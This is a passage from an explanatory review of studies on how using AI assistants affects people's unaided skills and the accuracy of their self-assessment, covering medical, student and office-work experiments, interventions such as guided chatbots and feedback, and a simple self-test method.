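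Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. But they had no comparison group either, and their less experienced doctors entered the last phase after an average of two years. Those doctors would probably have improved in that time anyway, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but it has the same problem.

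AI may even help people who are still in training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study had only six doctors, so the difference may well come from the individual doctors rather than the training.

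Doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies were not asked how many growths they thought they were finding or missing. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2024 article whose title raises the possibility that AI assistance speeds up the decay of skills "without performers' awareness", but their own results concern only the decay.

### A survey taken once

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) ask about the "persistent effects" of AI on students' intellectual development. They propose a cycle in which AI use weakens students' thinking habits, which leads to more AI use. Their evidence is a one-time survey of 299 students at five North American universities. Students who used AI more in their coursework reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand things. The association was strongest for reflection, where a student one standard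 deviation above average in AI use would score about 0.66 standard deviations lower.

A single survey can't show that anything persisted or changed. Students who don't much enjoy reflecting may be keener to hand work to a chatbot in the first place. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, not causes, but their talk of effects and cycles could easily lead readers to infer causation.

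The survey also didn't test what the students could do, so it doesn't measure overconfidence. If anything, the heaviest users described themselves unflatteringly. A student who admits that she rarely checks whether she has understood something may know her own habits well, even if those habits leave her with a poor idea of how much algebra she knows.

### Would exams and failures correct the error?

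The table compares the studies with the standard for a test over time.

| Study | Time covered | Unaided performance measured more than once | What people said about themselves | Comparison group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 15 minutes | Yes, in the last two experiments | No estimate among the main outcomes | Yes, randomly assigned |
| Rani and colleagues | Four weeks | Yes | Confidence in each answer, with no trend reported | No |
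| Barcaui | 45 days after studying | No | No estimate of their scores | Yes, randomly assigned |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About six months | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | One to two years on average | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | One survey | No | Their habits, not their knowledge | No |

The randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Barcaui show that people can do worse alone after using AI. So do the lower exam results of the GPT Base students in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues. The evidence from medicine is mixed. But none of the studies in the table shows whether or how people's self-knowledge changes over months of use.

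There are reasons to expect the misjudgment both to last and to grow. If someone's skill fades slowly while she gets good results with AI, she may have no chance to notice, and her overestimation will grow even if her opinion of herself stays the same. People may also avoid situations that would show them their mistake. In the third study by Yu and colleagues, participants who had started with AI were more likely to choose it again, even for easy tasks.

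On the other hand, a student who expects an eight on an exam and gets a five learns that she overestimated herself. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had worked with AI judged its benefits much more realistically than students who hadn't. They were judging the AI rather than themselves, but the result suggests that experience can correct people quickly.

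How quickly people correct their overconfidence probably depends on the feedback they get. An exam without AI gives a clear result within weeks. Homework marks don't help much if the student does her homework with a chatbot. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no signal, since the examination looks the same as one with nothing to find. Someone who mistakes a fake news photo for a real one may never find out either. If this is right, overconfidence should last longest in work where mistakes stay hidden, and studies of students who sit regular exams could make the problem look more temporary than it is.

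Researchers could test this with little extra work by adding score predictions to a design like Barcaui's. They would randomly assign students to have access to AI or not for a term, give everyone several closed-book tests, and ask them to predict their score before each one. Telling a random half of each group their results would show whether AI users learn to predict accurately when they get feedback, and whether their predictions drift further from their real scores when they don't.

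## What brings people's confidence closer to what they can do?

Researchers have found several ways to get people to do more of the thinking when they work with AI, and some of these may also improve what people can do without it. There is much less evidence that these methods help people judge their own abilities more accurately.

### Two ways to close the gap

An algebra student might expect to solve eight of ten problems without AI but solve only five. A remedy could change how much work she gives the chatbot, how well she does alone, or how accurately she predicts her score, but changing one may not change the others.

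Suppose she starts asking for hints instead of solutions and practises until she can solve eight. She no longer overestimates herself, although her opinion of her ability hasn't changed. If she instead sees her test result and lowers her prediction to five, she also stops overestimating herself, but she has learned no algebra. If practice brings her up to seven and encourages her to expect ten, she is better at algebra but just as overconfident as before.

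Simply telling people to be less confident could backfire, because they may respond by relying on AI more. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that, among students learning mathematical proofs, those who believed less in their own ability used the AI tools more, and those who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam. These findings are only correlations.

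### Feedback on how people use the AI

*Designing Against Deskilling*, by Sebastian Maier and three colleagues, describes the largest test of a remedy, a preregistered experiment from August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK. The experiment measured all three outcomes. Participants practised fraction arithmetic, predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without AI, and then tried to solve them.

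The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One group practised without AI, and another had an assistant that gave complete answers only to people who explicitly asked for them. The other three groups had the same assistant with feedback, a points scheme, or both.

The feedback appeared after each practice problem. An AI model read the person's chat and wrote a short note about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what they might notice about their own understanding on the next problem. For example, the model could write that "the practice on this one was reading it rather than doing it". A bar also showed how much of the work the assistant had done.

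Under the points scheme, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

| | Practice problems with a request for the complete answer | Test score without AI | Underestimate of own score (out of 6) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
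| AI only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Feedback lowered the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, where 1 means no effect) and raised the odds that they would solve a test problem (odds ratio 1.51). On average, the share of problems on which people asked for a complete answer fell by about 5 percentage points, and their test scores rose by about 5 points, or a third of a problem out of six.

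Both results are statistically fragile. The planned statistical tests were one-sided, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the test result runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, meaning no effect. People who got feedback did only about as well as people who had practised without AI.

The points scheme had no clear effect on either outcome. People with points used the assistant on fewer problems, even though they lost no points for asking for guidance. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points made the assistant less attractive without helping people work out what kind of help would be useful. Paying people for accuracy also didn't solve the problem in the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues or Marcoccia and colleagues.

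### Better behaviour without better self-knowledge

All five groups underestimated their test scores, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in the size of the error. The AI-only group expected to solve about 3.2 problems and solved 3.7, while the feedback group expected about 3.4 and solved 4.0, so expectations and scores rose by roughly similar amounts. By a rough calculation, the average error in the two groups with feedback differed from that in the two AI groups without it by only 0.03 problems. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.3 problems in either direction, which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one.

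Individual errors were no less spread out with feedback (standard deviation 1.71) than with AI only (1.60). They should have been if feedback had made both overestimators and underestimators more accurate while leaving the average error unchanged. Feedback had no detectable effect on metacognitive sensitivity either. The measure of sensitivity, AUC, was crude because each person gave only six answers, and it couldn't be calculated for the 303 of 704 people who got all six right or all six wrong.

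So feedback changed how people used the assistant and probably improved their scores a little, but the researchers detected no gain in self-knowledge. The design may explain this. The researchers had instructed the AI model not to comment on whether anyone's answers were right or how they might do on a later test. People learned from the notes how much the assistant had done, but not how many problems they could solve alone. Participants in every group also saw the correct solution after each practice problem, so they already had some evidence about their ability.

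Most importantly, these people weren't overconfident on average, so the feedback had no general overconfidence to reduce. Feedback might work differently for students like the GPT Tutor users in the Turkish experiment, who overrated their exam results relative to the control group.

People with AI only underestimated their results by less than people without AI did. The difference, 0.4 problems, is the largest in the table's fourth column. Tested alone, it would be barely statistically significant (p of about .04), but it is one of ten possible comparisons between groups and could easily be due to chance. If it is real, using AI raised people's confidence relative to their results, as the usual claim predicts, and made their estimates more accurate.

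Two event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues give another reason to doubt that people will judge themselves better if they ask AI for less help. In the first, confidence was a worse guide to accuracy among people who had asked for AI advice. In the second, the researchers decided who would see advice, and seeing it didn't change how well confidence matched accuracy. The researchers conclude that the problem comes from people choosing to rely on advice. But people who ask for advice might already be worse at judging themselves, and discouraging them from asking wouldn't change that.

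### Explaining, arguing and getting hints

Other researchers have changed what the chatbot does. Eleftheriou and colleagues built a web application called Deep3 and tested it with 85 people aged 19 to 27, most of them university students. Each person studied an academic concept and solved a puzzle about weighing coins, using one of four randomly assigned chatbots:

- An ordinary chatbot gave a full answer straight away.
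- A "future-self explanations" chatbot gave an answer and asked the student to explain it back. Despite the name, students explained it to the chatbot, which corrected their misunderstandings.
- A contrastive chatbot raised counterarguments and asked about plausible alternatives.
- A guided chatbot gave hints and withheld the solution unless the student pressed a button for it.

After each task, students rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher graded their answers. On the concept task, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 but scored 1.90 out of 3. Students who explained the answer back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36.

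If we convert both scales to percentages of their range, users of the ordinary chatbot rated themselves at 91% and scored 63%, a gap of 28 points. Students who explained back rated themselves at 83% and scored 79%, a gap of 4 points. Higher scores account for about two thirds of the difference between the two gaps, and lower ratings account for the rest. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe an "underconfidence effect" in the group that explained back, but by this conversion those students still rated themselves slightly too high. The conversion is rough, because a student who chooses 5 may not expect full marks.

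The guided chatbot produced the largest learning gain, with its users' grades on the puzzle 1.14 standard deviations higher than those of the ordinary chatbot's users. Only this difference in grades from the ordinary chatbot remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The better match between ratings and grades among students who explained back is promising but uncertain, because each group had only about 21 people. The three new chatbots also gave shorter answers than the ordinary one and offered quizzes and summaries, so explaining back may not be the only cause of the improvement.

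The effect of explaining back on effort is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes explaining back as imposing a higher workload, but the four groups' overall workload ratings did not differ reliably (p = .647). Among students who explained back, those who sent more messages reported more frustration. The paper also states that this group finished the concept task faster than the ordinary chatbot's users, but the sign of the reported statistic suggests that they took longer. Hard work wasn't necessarily unpleasant, since the contrastive chatbot's users reported the highest mental demand and the lowest frustration.

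In *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of one university statistics course, students with a guided chatbot were also the most likely to judge their performance accurately. Those with an unrestricted chatbot tended to underestimate their performance, and those with no chatbot tended to overestimate it. The researchers call these results exploratory. If they hold up, they suggest that guidance can improve self-judgment even where ordinary AI use doesn't cause overconfidence.

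### Planning before the AI writes

In office work, producing a good document usually matters more in the short term than whether the writer could have produced it alone. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, an October 2026 paper from Microsoft Research, describes an experiment in which 297 people in the United States used AI to write two briefs, such as a proposal on a four-day week for city employees.

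For the first brief, a randomly chosen half of the participants had to plan before the AI produced a draft. They used on-screen panels to specify the reader and the purpose of the brief, then to divide the task into parts. Everyone wrote the second brief with an ordinary chatbot.

| | With planning panels in the first task | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 28 minutes | 16 minutes |
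| Workload of the first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Workload of the second brief (1–10) | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Remembered the first brief's topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Remembered the second brief's topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

An AI judge rated the briefs of people who had used the panels (the planning group) slightly higher in both tasks, by 0.29 standard deviations in the first and 0.21 in the second. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs also preferred the planning group's. After the panels were removed, this group still wrote clearer and better-structured instructions to the AI.

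The memory results are only modest evidence that people were more engaged with their work, because remembering a topic is much easier than remembering an argument. Only 159 people answered the follow-up survey, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

People who used the panels rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control, although their work was better. The English pupils similarly preferred the chatbot to note-taking, so people may choose the tool that feels easiest even when another works better for them. Panel users also reported breaking the task into smaller steps but not setting clearer goals. Their later instructions to the AI improved in both respects, so they seem not to have noticed some of their own progress.

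The experiment doesn't show whether planning makes people's confidence more accurate, because the researchers didn't compare anyone's self-estimate with a result. People also had AI for both briefs, so the higher joint score on the second doesn't show what they could write alone.

### Simpler measures

Learners can try an answer before they ask the AI without any special software. In Ward's experiments, people who wrote down an answer before using Google predicted lower scores on a later test. The best evidence for doing this with a chatbot concerns creativity. *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) compared people who worked alone, people who used ChatGPT freely, and people who had to think of their own ideas before using it. Those who had thought first were more creative than both other groups on a second task without ChatGPT. This result doesn't show whether they also judged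 their creativity more accurately.

Asking for an answer first also gives researchers a confidence rating that the AI can't have influenced. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing the board game Othello had to choose a move and rate their confidence before an assistant became available. Those who thought aloud in their messages to the assistant later played better alone, though they may have been more attentive players anyway. To keep out skilled players, the researchers excluded people who chose the right first move with high confidence, which makes the data unsuitable for checking how accurate people's confidence was.

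A closed-book self-test gives the most direct evidence of what someone can do without AI. Homework doesn't provide this evidence. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, students randomly given earlier access to AI tools got higher homework scores, but the researchers detected no advantage on the later exam without AI. Evidence that self-tests improve self-judgment comes mostly from research without chatbots. *An Integrated Machine Learning and Hierarchical Variance Decomposition Pipeline* (2026) cites classroom research in which opportunities for self-evaluation improved calibration, while general training in monitoring one's own thinking did not always do so. In the closest result with AI, Klopukh found that ChatGPT study guides with blanks to fill in reduced overconfidence.

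The Deep3 experiment tested explaining back more directly. The Chilean students studied by Aslanov and Felmer also lowered their ratings of themselves after writing an explanation, but everyone in that experiment wrote one, so it can't show whether their ratings would have fallen anyway. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, describes giving people tasks after an explanation as a promising way to counter a false sense of understanding.

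Applying an explanation to a new problem is a stricter test than restating it, because a learner can sometimes repeat an explanation without being able to use it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

Delaying the self-rating is the least tested of these measures. It makes sense in theory, because a solution still fresh in someone's mind can feel better learned than it is. But Maier and colleagues asked for predictions right after practice, Kreijkes and colleagues asked pupils for ratings right after studying, and neither group compared those answers with ones given a day or two later. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) tested a different measure, delaying access to the AI. It compared students whose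 access was controlled by an algorithm with students who always or never had AI, and found no differences in how they described their own metacognition on a questionnaire. Such questionnaires are weak evidence, since people who misjudge their knowledge may also misjudge how well they monitor it.

Labelling the AI's contributions may help people tell their own work from the AI's, as it seems to have done for the ten trip planners studied by Kim and colleagues. If the labels are made at the time, people also don't have to remember a week later which ideas were theirs. But a student who knows that a chatbot solved seven problems still doesn't know how many of them she could now solve herself. The bar in Maier's experiment was such a label, and people who saw it along with the written notes did not predict their scores any better.

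### How to measure the gap

A learner can measure her own overestimation with a short test. Suppose Clara studies algebra with a chatbot.

1. A teacher or classmate picks ten problems of the kind she has practised, which she hasn't seen before.
2. She waits at least a day after her last session with the chatbot, so that the test is more like an exam.
3. She writes down how many of the ten she expects to solve without AI, notes or the internet.
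4. She solves them alone and writes a confidence rating from 0 to 100 next to each answer.
5. She marks her answers with a reliable answer key and subtracts her score from her prediction.

These could be her results over three weeks, with new problems each time:

| | Predicted | Solved alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Week 2 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Week 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The gap shrinks at first because Clara lowers her predictions and gets better at algebra. By the third week, she slightly underestimates herself. But a gap of one or two problems on a single test could easily be luck. If someone has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems, their score will vary from test to test with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6 problems.

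Her confidence ratings tell her which answers to recheck only if they are clearly lower for her wrong answers than for her right ones.

A teacher can do the same with a whole class, where luck mostly averages out. The predictions shouldn't count towards a grade, because a pupil who predicted a low score could make it come true by leaving problems blank. To find out how much of the overestimate is due to AI, the teacher can randomly choose which topics each pupil studies with a chatbot. If pupils overestimate their scores by an average of 2.5 problems on those topics and 1.5 on the others, the chatbot accounts for about one problem of the overestimate.
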